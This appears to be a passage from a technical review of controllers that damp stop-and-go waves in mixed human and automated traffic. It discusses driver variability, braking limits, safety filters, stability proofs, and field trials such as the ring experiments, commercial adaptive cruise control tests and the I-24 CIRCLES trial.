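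### Adjusting the controller to the conditions

*Human Driving Centered Gain Scheduling Control of Mixed Platoons* analyses in advance how randomly people drive and uses the results in the traffic model, the estimator and the controller. An algorithm then looks for the controller that best reduces the effect of this randomness within set safety limits.

The resulting H-infinity bound is only as reliable as the driver study it is based on. A scheduled controller also needs a proof that covers the changes between settings, because a system that is stable at every fixed speed can still become unstable while the speed changes. The paper evaluates its controllers in simulation.

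### Control without a driver model

Data-driven predictive control works without estimates of α, β, κ or τ. *DeeP-LCC* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) bases its method on Willems' fundamental lemma. The lemma states that if a recording of a linear system is varied enough, every motion the system can make over a short period is a weighted sum of stretches of that recording.

The controller first records how the traffic responds to changes in the lead car's speed and the automated cars' accelerations. While driving, it looks for weighted sums of recorded stretches that match the last few seconds. It uses the continuation of each sum to predict what the traffic will do next under a particular sequence of commands. The controller chooses the sequence that minimizes its objective function while keeping the gaps within safe limits, applies the first command, and repeats the process at the next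 time step.

This avoids errors in fitting a driver model but still requires assumptions about drivers. The earlier version of the method, *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2021), derives its theory from a linearised traffic model. The lemma is exact only if drivers respond linearly, the measurements contain no noise, and people drive as they did during the recording. The safe limits apply to the predicted gaps but do not limit the head-to-tail gain at every frequency, so the method does not provide the kind of string-stability guarantee that μ analysis gives.

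*Implementation and Experimental Validation of Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022) runs the controller on a cloud server, which collects the data and estimates the steady speed and spacing. The method needs only quantities that the system can measure, but every command depends on the radio link.

Later versions address noise and nonlinear driving. *Robust Data-EnablEd Predictive Leading Cruise Control via Reachability Analysis* (2024) adds reachable sets, which contain every state the traffic could reach given the data and an assumed limit on the noise. If every state in the set keeps safe gaps, the real traffic will too, provided the noise stays within that limit. *Robust Nonlinear Data-Driven Predictive Control for Mixed Vehicle Platoons* (2025) combines reachable sets with the Koopman operator, which represents a nonlinear system as a linear one with more variables. *Mitigating Traffic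 Oscillations in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) uses a neural network to find such variables, but the network has a limited number of them, so the linear representation is usually approximate. *Direct Data-driven Predictive Control* (2026) aims to reduce computation and applies the approach to saving fuel.

### How much do real drivers vary?

A tolerance of 20 per cent around the nominal delay of 0.9 seconds covers delays from 0.72 to 1.08 seconds, and the same tolerance covers time gaps from about 1.4 to 2.1 seconds. Ge and Orosz made more than ten thousand estimates for each of two drivers on the same road, and the average delays were 1.16 and 0.89 seconds. The first driver's average is 29 per cent above the nominal delay, which is outside the tolerance.

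The estimates for each driver also varied over time. Ge and Orosz report variances of 0.19 and 0.12, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.35 seconds, or nearly 40 per cent of the average delay. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, only about 40 per cent lie within 20 per cent of that driver's average. But the paper gives the variances in seconds rather than seconds squared, so they may be standard deviations, in which case about 80 per cent of the estimates lie within that range. Some of the variation also comes from the estimation method, which is limited to steps of 0.1 seconds.

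The design can still work when a driver falls outside the range. If both drivers have a delay of 1.16 seconds and are otherwise nominal, design A has a gain of only 0.38 for the 13-second oscillation and 0.43 for an eight-second one. But the μ analysis for 20 per cent uncertainty does not cover these drivers, so the designer has to check them separately.

Drivers also differ in how strongly they respond. Among the eight drivers whom Chandler and colleagues measured, sensitivity multiplied by delay varied by a factor of more than five. Errors of up to 20 per cent in both sensitivity and delay cover a factor of 2.25, and errors of up to 30 per cent cover about 3.4, so no single nominal driver with either tolerance could represent all eight.

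Time gaps pose a similar problem. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues had 11 people follow a car that repeated the same speed changes, for 109 runs in total. At each speed, most time gaps clustered around a typical value, but there was a long tail of much larger ones, so a range of 20 or 30 per cent cannot contain them all. For slow oscillations, these longer gaps are harmless because they make these designs more stable. The speed above which the most cautious gaps began to widen faster varied from about 14 to 34 km/h, so κ depends on the speed and the driver.

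The same driver can also respond differently to similar events. *Experimental validation of connected automated vehicle design among human-driven vehicles* (Ge, Avedisov and colleagues, 2018) describes a road experiment in which a car braked twice in nearly the same way, about 40 seconds apart. The driver behind slowed to 10 m/s the first time and to 13.5 m/s the second. In a model with fixed settings, the driver slowed to about 10.5 m/s both times. μ analysis assumes that each driver's numbers stay constant, so a wider range for those numbers would not fully account for this behaviour.

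A guarantee for every driver in a range may also be stricter than traffic requires. *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* draws driver settings at random for lines of 30 vehicles. One line damped a braking disturbance even though eight of its vehicles were string unstable. Another line, with nine string-stable vehicles, amplified it. The drivers in both lines came from the same distributions, so a designer could estimate how often a line amplifies disturbances instead of requiring that none does. That would allow a wider range of drivers, but some lines would still amplify disturbances.

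## What can go wrong that a linear stability test does not see?

μ analysis allows for wrong numbers in the driver model, but not for a wrong model. Like the other gain tests, it assumes that the cars stay in one lane and close to steady driving. Real disturbances can be large, people don't respond in proportion to every small change, and other drivers can move into the gap.

### When the brakes reach their limit

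An ACC car with k1 = k2 = 1 and a time gap of 1 second passes the gain test comfortably, and its transfer function simplifies to 1/(1 + s). In the linear model, this car damps every oscillation, never overshoots a change of speed, and never brakes harder than the car ahead.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a gap of 32 metres to the car ahead, including a standstill distance of 2 metres. The car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s². The table shows what happens if it slows to 18 m/s and if it stops.

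| Hardest braking the follower can do | Follower's lowest speed if the car ahead slows to 18 m/s | Result if the car ahead stops |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 m/s | Follower stops 2 metres behind |
| 5 m/s² | 18 m/s | Collision at 42 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 16 m/s | Collision at a speed difference of 65 km/h |

With its braking limited to 3 m/s², the follower is still doing 26 m/s when the car ahead reaches 18 m/s. By the time the follower has slowed to 18 m/s, it is nearly 6 metres too close and has to drive more slowly than the car ahead to restore the gap. Its speed falls by 14 m/s, compared with 12 m/s for the car ahead, so it amplifies this large disturbance by 17 per cent even though it damps every small oscillation.

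If the follower can brake at no more than 5 m/s², no control law could prevent the collision. The car ahead stops in 56 metres, and the follower needs 90 metres even if it brakes fully at the same instant. The 34-metre difference is more than the gap between them.

If the next car uses the same law and has the same limit, it does not amplify the disturbance again, because its predecessor never brakes harder than 3 m/s². But in a mixed platoon, the next driver may brake much harder, and an automated car behind that driver is again following a car that brakes harder than its own limit allows.

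Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026), in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, include these limits in the design. When a follower is faster than the car ahead, their controller adds an extra distance to the desired gap:

(own speed² − speed of the car ahead²) / 2δ

Here δ is the deceleration that every vehicle in the platoon can achieve even on the steepest slope. If δ is 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s behind one travelling at 10 m/s adds 30 metres to its required spacing. The controller also temporarily relaxes its spacing requirement when the engine cannot supply the required acceleration. Trakas and colleagues prove that automated vehicles with different masses and braking limits do not collide, and that the growth in speed variation from each car to the next is bounded.

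The proof requires long time gaps. For the first simulated platoon, which never exceeds 10 m/s, the time gap must be more than 4.6 seconds. For the second, in which vehicles of 400 and 2,600 kg travel at up to 26 m/s, it must be more than 385 seconds. This figure is so large because the worst-case calculation combines the weakest relative engine power with the lightest vehicle, although the light vehicles in the simulation have the strongest acceleration for their weight. The simulation of this platoon used a base time gap of 1.1 seconds instead. None of the 20 followers collided, but the smallest gap was only 0.3 metres.

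Cars in stop-and-go traffic also pass through a wide range of speeds, so a driver like the one in Zheng and colleagues' model would amplify oscillations at some speeds and damp them at others. A stationary car cannot slow down further, so its gain has no clear meaning.

### String stability and collision avoidance

Cars in a string-stable platoon can still collide, as the example shows. Li and colleagues make the same point and therefore add separate headway conditions to their stability condition. A platoon can also avoid collisions without being string stable. A car that stopped whenever the car ahead slowed slightly would rarely hit it, but would turn every small slowdown into a large one.

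For some control laws, safety and string stability are related. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis, 2026) derives a safety condition for the simple ACC law, k2h ≥ 1. A car that meets this condition and starts with a large enough gap never collides or reverses. It also passes the energy test, k1h² + 2k2h ≥ 2, and the peak test, (k1h + k2)² ≥ 4k1, but passing either test does not ensure that a car meets the safety condition. With k1 = 2, k2 = 0.1 and a time gap of 1 second, a car passes the energy test but fails the safety condition. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s to a stop, this follower stops about 0.6 metres closer than its standstill distance, even with unlimited brakes.

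The safety result assumes that the car can carry out every command. The car in the table satisfies k2h ≥ 1 but still crashes if its braking is limited to 5 m/s².

### What does a safety filter do to damping?

Engineers can also design a controller for damping and then add a filter that overrides unsafe commands. The filter usually uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (2024) gives the standard condition, which limits how fast this quantity may fall as it approaches zero. A car that starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition stays safe.

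For example, let B be the gap beyond the standstill distance, minus a safe time gap hₛ multiplied by the car's own speed. If B may fall no faster than γB, where γ is a setting that the designer chooses, the car's acceleration must not exceed

(γ/hₛ) B + (1/hₛ) (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The filter outputs the smaller of the original command and this limit. The limit is itself an ACC law, with k1 = γ/hₛ and k2 = 1/hₛ, so the car's transfer function is 1/(1 + hₛs) while the limit applies.

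This filter therefore doesn't amplify disturbances, but it may damp them less than the controller it overrides. With a safe time gap of 1 second, the gain for a 15-second oscillation is 0.92, which is enough to offset one of the drivers that Hajdu and colleagues measured, while a controller with a gain of 0.8 would offset three.

*Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and Molnar, 2023) applies such a filter to an automated car that leads several connected human drivers. The car's original controller makes the group head-to-tail string stable. At each moment, the filter changes that controller's command as little as is needed to keep the gaps safe. The automated car's own gap is a hard constraint, while the gaps of the drivers behind are soft constraints, which the filter may violate at a penalty.

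These constraints can conflict. If the car ahead brakes while the driver behind is following too closely, the automated car has to brake harder to protect its own gap and more gently to protect the driver's. Giving priority to its own gap resolves the conflict, but the automated car then can't absolutely guarantee the driver behind a safe gap.

Yu and colleagues report that traffic was both string stable and safe in simulations that included recorded trajectories of real cars. But their head-to-tail test applies to the original linear controller, so its result doesn't hold when the filter changes a command. Their model also gives drivers no reaction delay, which matters because the filter has to predict how they will respond.

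### Human drivers create their own disturbances

Experiments by Jiang and colleagues show that human drivers do not all settle at the leader's speed, even when the leader tries to hold it constant. The gain tests do not capture this because they only describe how a driver passes on a disturbance from ahead, and a leader at a perfectly constant speed creates none. *Common feature of concave growth pattern of oscillations* (2016) describes the experiments, which used 25 cars on a 3.2-kilometre stretch of road without traffic signals in Hefei. The lead driver tried to hold a set speed, and the others followed as they normally would, without overtaking.

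*Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) reports that speed variation grew along a line of cars. In most of the patterns it shows, the speeds of the rear cars fluctuated by more than 20 km/h. When the leader drove at about 7 km/h, the rear cars repeatedly had to stop. *On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them* (2015) reports that gaps also varied considerably behind a car whose speed was almost constant.

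In the experiment, the standard deviation of speed rose almost linearly along the line behind a very slow leader. Behind faster leaders it rose concavely, with each extra car adding less than the one before. This was unexpected because traditional car-following models predict that speed variation at first grows faster and faster along the line, as it would if every driver multiplied the disturbance by the same gain above 1.

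*A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) found concave growth in a second experiment. Speed variation did not differ significantly from the first experiment, but acceleration varied much more because the researchers had asked drivers to follow closely. Individual runs differ widely, as *Empirical analysis and simulation of the evolution concavity of traffic oscillations* (2015) shows for a leader driving at about 38 km/h. Oscillations can therefore grow on average even though small speed changes faded in the single run that Zhou and colleagues show.

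*On the role of speed adaptation and spacing indifference in traffic instability* (2016) explains the concave shape by assuming that drivers ignore changes in spacing within a certain range, adapt their speed to the car ahead, and add small random variations. If each driver copies the speed ahead and adds an independent variation with standard deviation σ, the variances add, so the standard deviation at the nth follower is σ√n. It is σ at the first follower, 2σ at the fourth, and 4σ at the sixteenth.

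### What random variation does to the counting rule

To combine both effects, suppose each driver multiplies the speed variation of the vehicle ahead by a gain g, the same at all frequencies, and adds an independent variation of 1 km/h. The table shows the resulting standard deviation of speed, in km/h, behind a leader at constant speed.

| Driver's gain | 10th follower | 25th follower | 100th follower |
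|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 18 |
| 1.05 | 4.0 | 10 | More than 400 (impossible on a road) |

With a gain of 1.01, growth stays concave for about the first 35 followers before it accelerates, so a 25-car experiment cannot show that human drivers have a gain of 1 or less. It does count against a gain as high as 1.05 in this simple model, because growth would then accelerate from about the seventh follower. Growth near the rear can also be concave simply because speeds cannot fall below zero or rise without limit.

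A gain estimated from the first few cars would be badly misleading. If drivers have a gain of 1 and add random variation, the second follower's speed varies 1.41 times as much as the first's. Multiplying by 1.41 at every car would predict a roughly 4,000-fold increase by the 25th follower, but the actual increase is fivefold.

The counting rule is also misleading about what automated cars achieve. For drivers with a gain of exactly 1, the rule requires no automated cars, yet speed variation keeps growing along the line. If every tenth car is automated and halves the variation that reaches it, the standard deviation settles into a repeating pattern between 1.7 and 3.5 km/h, however long the line is. If every fifth car is automated, it varies between about 1.2 and 2.3 km/h. Traffic therefore doesn't become stable at some minimum share of automated cars, but gets somewhat smoother with each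 one added. This calculation overstates the damping of slow variations, which an automated car hardly reduces.

Drivers who ignore spacing errors within some range affect the count in a different way. Within that range, a driver responds only to speed, so a1 is zero and a2 equals a3. Without a delay, such a driver damps every oscillation. The driver corrects the gap only when the error leaves the range, and a linear model fitted to the data averages the two behaviours. In the count for Bahavarnia and Taha's drivers, the slowest oscillations set the limit, and the response to the gap matters most for those oscillations. If they change the gaps too little for drivers to respond, the calculated limit may not apply.

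### Lane changes and cut-ins

A car that leaves a long gap to damp disturbances also leaves room for another car to cut in. Suppose a car travelling at the speed of the traffic enters the 32-metre gap in the earlier example, leaving 12 metres in front of the automated car. The automated car is now 20 metres too close. With braking limited to 3 m/s², the ACC law slows it by about 22 km/h before the gap recovers.

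The drivers behind have to respond to this slowdown even if traffic ahead was steady. A gentler controller would slow the car less but leave it too close to the car ahead for longer. Frequent cut-ins also increase travel time. At 108 km/h, a car that keeps a 3-second gap but loses half of it to a cut-in once a minute has to drive about 0.8 m/s slower on average than the car ahead to restore the gap.

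Lane changes also limit how well single-lane experiments represent motorways. The 2015 comparison of the Hefei data with real traffic suggests that some drivers in the experiment left more space than they would on a multilane road, and that this reduced the growth of speed variation. *Safety-Critical Lane-Change Control for CAV Platoons in Mixed Autonomy Traffic* (2023) applies control barrier functions to the safety of a platoon's lane changes and considers four dangerous scenarios. The disturbance that a lane change creates for the cars behind is a separate problem.

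Steering errors can also grow along a platoon, even one that passes every test of speed and spacing. *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (Li, Darbha and Zhou, 2026) considers vehicles that follow the path of the one ahead, for instance because it blocks their view of the road. The paper proves that onboard sensing alone cannot guarantee that deviations from the intended path shrink along the platoon, but that a suitable controller with radio communication can.

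### Do people drive differently near automated cars?

The driver models are based mostly on how people follow other human drivers. If people behave differently around automated cars, the measured settings may no longer apply.

*Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) reports a supervised online experiment with 36 drivers. Aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious around automated vehicles, and were more likely to behave aggressively towards them, than with human-driven vehicles. The experiment collected these responses by questionnaire, so it did not measure following distances or reaction times.

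If drivers like the one Hajdu and colleagues measured shortened their time gap slightly, from 1.67 to 1.4 seconds, and changed nothing else, an automated car with a 3-second time gap could offset only about three of them, instead of between five and six.

Crash records give some evidence that people do not follow automated cars recklessly. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymo cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars in the same areas and years. This does not show whether people followed at normal distances, because a car that brakes more smoothly can have fewer rear-end crashes even if drivers follow it more closely.

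*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* uses a driving simulator to separate people's response to how the car ahead moves from their response to how it looks. Participants follow a car that either looks automated or does not, and that drives either like an automated car or like a person. If people respond only to the car's movement, a sufficiently accurate driver model could already include the effect. If they respond to its appearance, the model needs different parameters for the same driver behind a car that looks automated.

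### What can nonlinear proofs guarantee?

Some proofs of string stability do not require small disturbances. Theodosis and colleagues use the law

acceleration = (speed of the car ahead − own speed)/h + β χ(v) σ(E)

where E is the gap minus the gap the car should have. The function σ has the same sign as E and can level off for large errors. The factor χ falls to zero at standstill and at the speed limit, which keeps the car's speed between the two. β is a positive setting.

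The gap error E changes at a rate equal to the speed difference between the cars minus the time gap h times the follower's acceleration. Substituting the control law cancels the speed difference and leaves −hβχσ(E), so the gap error never grows, whatever the car ahead does. If the follower starts with the correct gap, it follows the speed of the car ahead with a lag, and neither the energy nor the peak of a speed disturbance increases. This holds even if the cars have different time gaps.

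The proof compares each car only with the one ahead, so it also covers an automated car behind a human driver, provided that driver keeps within the speed limit. But it guarantees only that the automated car doesn't amplify that driver's disturbance, which is not enough to offset the amplification by other drivers. It also assumes that the car carries out commands instantly. The researchers expect the results to hold with a short actuator lag, and their simulations support this, but they leave proving it to future work.

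Trakas and colleagues' theorem accounts for the braking limit but allows a disturbance to grow somewhat. Each follower's speed stays within the range of speeds of the car ahead, plus an allowance. With the values in their first simulation, this allowance is about 1.4 m/s on a road where the maximum speed is 10 m/s. Allowances can add up from car to car, so the theorem does not prove that a disturbance shrinks along the line.

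Input-to-state string stability limits how large errors can become in a platoon of any length, given the size of the starting errors and outside disturbances. This rules out errors that grow without bound but allows some amplification.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilizing vehicular platoons mixed with regular human-piloted vehicles*, apply this idea to a line of cars behind one connected automated car. They assume that all the "human-piloted" cars have ACC and follow the researchers' control law, and they represent human driving as a bounded disturbance added to each car's acceleration. Their "constant time headway" rule makes the desired distance depend on the speed difference between two cars. That difference is zero at steady speed, so the rule amounts to a constant-spacing policy.

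In *On L∞ string stability of nonlinear bidirectional asymmetric heterogeneous platoon systems*, Monteil, Russo and Shorten (2018) limit the largest momentary error when disturbances act on any vehicle. The vehicles can differ, respond nonlinearly, and use information from the cars ahead and behind. Designers can choose each vehicle's controller separately, as long as its responses meet the paper's conditions. Because designers cannot choose a human driver's responses, they would have to measure those responses and check whether they meet the conditions.

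Reaction delay remains a problem even when human error is treated as a disturbance of limited size. Suppose a person drives the follower in the braking example and does nothing for the first 0.9 seconds. By then, the ACC law would command braking of about 10 m/s², so the assumed limit on human error must be at least that large. The proof would still hold, but the guaranteed limit on gap errors could be too loose to rule out a collision.

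## What have experiments with real cars shown?

Human drivers can create a traffic jam with no obstacle on the road. In 2008, a Japanese group led by Yuki Sugiyama published an experiment in which people drove 22 evenly spaced cars round a single-lane circular track with no junctions or bottlenecks. As Korbmacher and colleagues describe it, small fluctuations in the drivers' behaviour grew into a jam. The jam then travelled backwards round the circle at about the speed of a jam on a highway.

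Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009), from the same group, report in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* that the jam appeared after roughly ten minutes. Metastable traffic can survive small disturbances but not large ones, so the experiment does not prove that any driver had a gain above 1. Drivers also disturb traffic outside ring experiments. In Jiang and colleagues' platoons, speed variation grew behind a leader who tried to hold a constant speed.

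### One controlled car among twenty drivers

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the ring experiment in Arizona with one car whose speed they could control. The track was 260 metres long and held 21 or 22 cars, so just under 5 per cent of the cars were automated. The average gap between cars was about 7 metres. In each run, everyone drove normally until a wave formed, and the researchers let it continue for at least 45 seconds before controlling the car.

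The researchers tried three ways of controlling the car's speed. In run A, an algorithm called FollowerStopper held a speed chosen by an observer and slowed the car only when the gap ahead became too short. It began to slow at a gap of 6 metres when the car and the one ahead were moving at the same speed, and at 15 metres when the gap was closing at 3 m/s. In run B, a trained driver controlled the speed by hand, with instructions to average 14 mph and later 16 mph unless safety required a lower speed. In run C, the car calculated its own target speed from its average over the past 38 seconds, about one lap, and drove up to 1 m/s faster than that average when the gap was wide.

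The table compares traffic during the wave with traffic under control, averaged over all the cars.

| Run | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Fuel use (litres per 100 km) | Flow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, FollowerStopper | 3.31 → 0.64 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B, trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
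| C, own average speed | 3.85 → 1.74 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

Speed variation fell by 81, 50 and 55 per cent in runs A, B and C, and fuel use fell by 43, 22 and 28 per cent. In run B, a person with a speedometer halved the variation, which suggests that the driving strategy matters more than the automation.

These figures somewhat overstate the benefits of control because, where a run had several controlled periods, the table uses the best one. Each type of control also had only one run. In run A, the best period was 55 seconds at a set speed of 7.5 m/s. When the researchers returned to that speed later in the run, the standard deviation of speed was 1.14 m/s instead of 0.64. In run C, control only brought speed variation back to about its level before the wave. Fuel use was still 18 per cent higher than before the wave, and flow was 21 per cent lower.

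The ring made the controlled car's task easier. Nobody could cut in, and the wave kept coming back to the car, so the car could act on it repeatedly. In its first 96 seconds, more than two laps, FollowerStopper weakened the wave but did not remove it. An observer could also find the right speed by timing laps. At 7.5 m/s the car matched the traffic almost exactly, but at 8 m/s it kept catching up with the car ahead and the wave returned. On a highway the right speed changes along the road, and an observer cannot find it this way.

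Stern and colleagues asked the other drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the wave themselves. This instruction makes it easier to attribute the improvement to the controlled car, but it probably also made the uncontrolled traffic worse. That may explain why waves appeared within one to three minutes, compared with roughly ten minutes in the Japanese experiment.

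When its gap is long enough, FollowerStopper does not respond to the car ahead, so its gain is zero. This is how one car could offset the amplification from twenty drivers. The result provides little evidence about a car that has to keep following its leader.

### Do production cruise-control systems amplify disturbances?

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted the ACC law described earlier, with gains k1 and k2 and a time gap h, to tests in which a lead car alternated between steady speeds of 55 and 49 mph while the test car followed with its ACC on. They also added a delay to the data about the car ahead. All seven car models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting.

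The fitted time gaps were 0.5 to 1.1 seconds at the shortest setting and 1.7 to 2.1 seconds at the longest. The fitted delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. The fitting program limited delays to 1 second, and three of the fourteen fits came within 0.01 seconds of that limit, so some real delays may be longer.

However, a bigger problem than delay is that the systems respond too gently to changes ahead. Without any delay, this law is string stable if k1h² + 2k2h is at least 2, but the fitted values give only 0.30 to 0.89. With the same gains and no delay, the cars would need time gaps of 2.5 to 5.6 seconds, whereas the longest gap in the international standard is 2.2 seconds. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the gentle response to manufacturers putting comfort and smooth driving first.

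Gunter and colleagues also ran the eight-vehicle test mentioned earlier to check the result on the road. Seven identical cars, with ACC at the shortest following-distance setting, followed a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the last one dropped below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off.

The slowdown grew from 6 to 25 mph. A review by Korbmacher and colleagues gives its final size as 19 mph, but in the original paper 19 mph is the increase. The slowdown therefore grew by an average of about 23 per cent per follower, not the 15 to 18 per cent implied by the review's figure. The fitted model also underestimated the slowdown, predicting that the last car would slow only to about 34 mph.

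The next table compares the gains of this car model, calculated from its fitted values, with those of the human driver that Hajdu and colleagues measured.

| Period of the oscillation | Measured driver | ACC, shortest gap | ACC, longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 1.075 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 30 s | 1.042 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| 60 s | 1.014 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| 90 s | 1.006 | 1.09 | 1.16 |

The ACC car damps the 15-second oscillations that this driver amplifies most, but amplifies slow oscillations far more than the driver does. At a period of 90 seconds, one such car at its shortest following setting amplifies oscillations as much as 13 of these drivers combined. Whether ACC makes traffic smoother than people do therefore depends on how slow the disturbances are. Gunter and colleagues accept that commercial ACC might still outperform human drivers, and leave that comparison to future work.

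Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found the same mixture of damping and amplification in an earlier study, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. They fitted a model to field data from a 2015 luxury electric car. The car's adaptive cruise control was string unstable at both gap settings, but platoons of moderate size could still damp some disturbances.

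The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a series of tests, which Korbmacher and colleagues review. In 2018, Makridis and co-authors found that ACC cars took about as long to react as human drivers. They later tested five cars from four manufacturers at the AstaZero track in Sweden and found response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds and clear signs of string instability. Ciuffo and co-authors then tested ten cars at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary, got the same result, and proposed requirements that ACC systems should meet to be string stable.

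An observed response time includes both the delay and the lag that even a follower with no delay would show. That lag probably explains part of why these response times are longer than the fitted delays of under a second. If the response times were pure delay, a car that responded only to the gap and the two speeds would need a time gap of 3.4 to 5 seconds.

Makridis and co-authors also compiled OpenACC, a public database of car-following experiments. In their analysis, short time-gap settings led to instability, while longer ones promoted string stability. This seems to conflict with the results for the seven American-market models, which were unstable even at their longest settings.

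The results may differ because the studies considered different disturbances. At its longest setting, the car in the table reduces a 30-second oscillation by a quarter but enlarges a 60-second one by 13 per cent. It would therefore look string stable in a test with brief slowdowns, even though it fails the gain test.

Korbmacher and colleagues describe a trial by Knoop and co-authors in which seven cars with ACC and lane centring drove together on public roads for almost 500 km. Other drivers kept cutting in, and platoons of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked a collision. The radio communication in CACC seems to help. When Milanés and Shladover tested four cars that had both systems, the cars were string unstable with ACC and string stable with CACC.

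The production systems in these tests date from about 2015 to 2021. Manufacturers can change their control software between model years, so cars sold in 2025 or 2026 may behave differently.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest open-road trial took place near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. CIRCLES, a consortium of universities that worked with several carmakers, put 100 controlled cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24. The fleet drove 22,752 miles over five days. According to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), the mathematician Benjamin Seibold expected the cars to make traffic steadier and save a significant amount of fuel, but not to eliminate congestion.

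*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the control system. A central computer, the Speed Planner, estimated traffic conditions along the road and sent each car a target speed. It combined commercial traffic data, which arrived about three minutes late, with reports that the fleet's own cars sent every second. The reports matter because a jam moving backwards at 5 m/s covers 900 metres in three minutes.

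Of the 100 cars, 97 kept the manufacturer's ACC. An on-board computer electronically pressed the cruise-control buttons to change the car's maximum speed and gap setting. The available time gaps were about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, chose both settings. The speed setting could be at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's own recent speed.

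A car controlled in this way can damp a wave even if its ACC is string unstable. While the speed setting is below the speed of the car ahead, the car holds that setting and the gap grows. When the car ahead slows down, the extra gap absorbs some of the slowdown. Once the gap has closed, the manufacturer's ACC takes over and responds as usual.

Lee and colleagues used simulation to choose among 12 vehicle controllers and two versions of the Speed Planner. In the simulation, the lead car replayed a recording of a real driver, followed by the automated car and then a row of modelled drivers. They gave the modelled drivers settings that made them string unstable, so that waves would grow. The choice therefore relied on an assumption about how much people amplify disturbances.

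Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, measured the effect of one of the other cars, a Toyota RAV4 whose acceleration they controlled directly. Its controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. One of them moved the car towards a target speed, either from the Speed Planner or from the recent average speed of the car ahead. Another anticipated what the car ahead would do. The third kept the car below a safe speed:

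safe speed = √(2b × (gap − standstill distance + speed of the car ahead² / 2c))

Here b and c are the maximum braking decelerations of the RAV4 and the car ahead. Unlike the linear ACC law, this formula accounts for the brakes' limits. In the earlier braking example, both cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 32 metres, b is 5 m/s² and c is 8 m/s². The safe speed is then 29.4 m/s, so the follower would already be slowing down before the car ahead braked.

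On the morning of 16 November, the RAV4 drove 9.3 km in the third of four lanes. The researchers expected 1 to 3 per cent of the surrounding vehicles to be automated. I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 roadside cameras, recorded the path of every vehicle on a 4.2-mile section. The researchers followed one stop-and-go wave through the lane and compared speeds ahead of and behind the RAV4.

The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² over the 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 m²/s² over the 400 metres behind, a drop of 52 per cent. The ring results use standard deviation, which is the square root of variance. By that measure, the variation in speed fell from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s, or 31 per cent, compared with 50 to 81 per cent on the ring. The effect also weakened with distance.

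| Distance behind the car included | Speed variance compared with the 1,400 m ahead |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

Each row covers all the traffic from the RAV4 back to the stated distance, so the smooth traffic just behind the car also improves the figures for longer distances. If every 200-metre stretch contributed about the same amount of data, the variance between 600 and 800 metres back was close to the variance ahead of the car, and beyond 800 metres it was about one and a half times as high or more.

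Hayat and colleagues state that oscillations reappeared after about 600 metres. At 10 m/s, a driver with a time gap of 1.67 seconds takes up roughly 25 metres of road, including the car, so 600 metres of lane holds about 24 cars.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the RAV4. Some evidence suggests a real effect. The car held a steady speed while those ahead stopped and started, and the cars just behind matched its speed. In the leftmost lane, which had no automated car nearby, the same wave passed through the whole stretch. But the researchers give speed variances only for the RAV4's own lane. A wave can strengthen or weaken by itself as it moves along a road, and observing one wave does not show how often that happens. Other cars from the fleet may also have influenced the same traffic.

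The control was also partly manual. The system could engage only above 20 mph, and if it switched off in slow traffic, the driver followed its commands by hand, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat.

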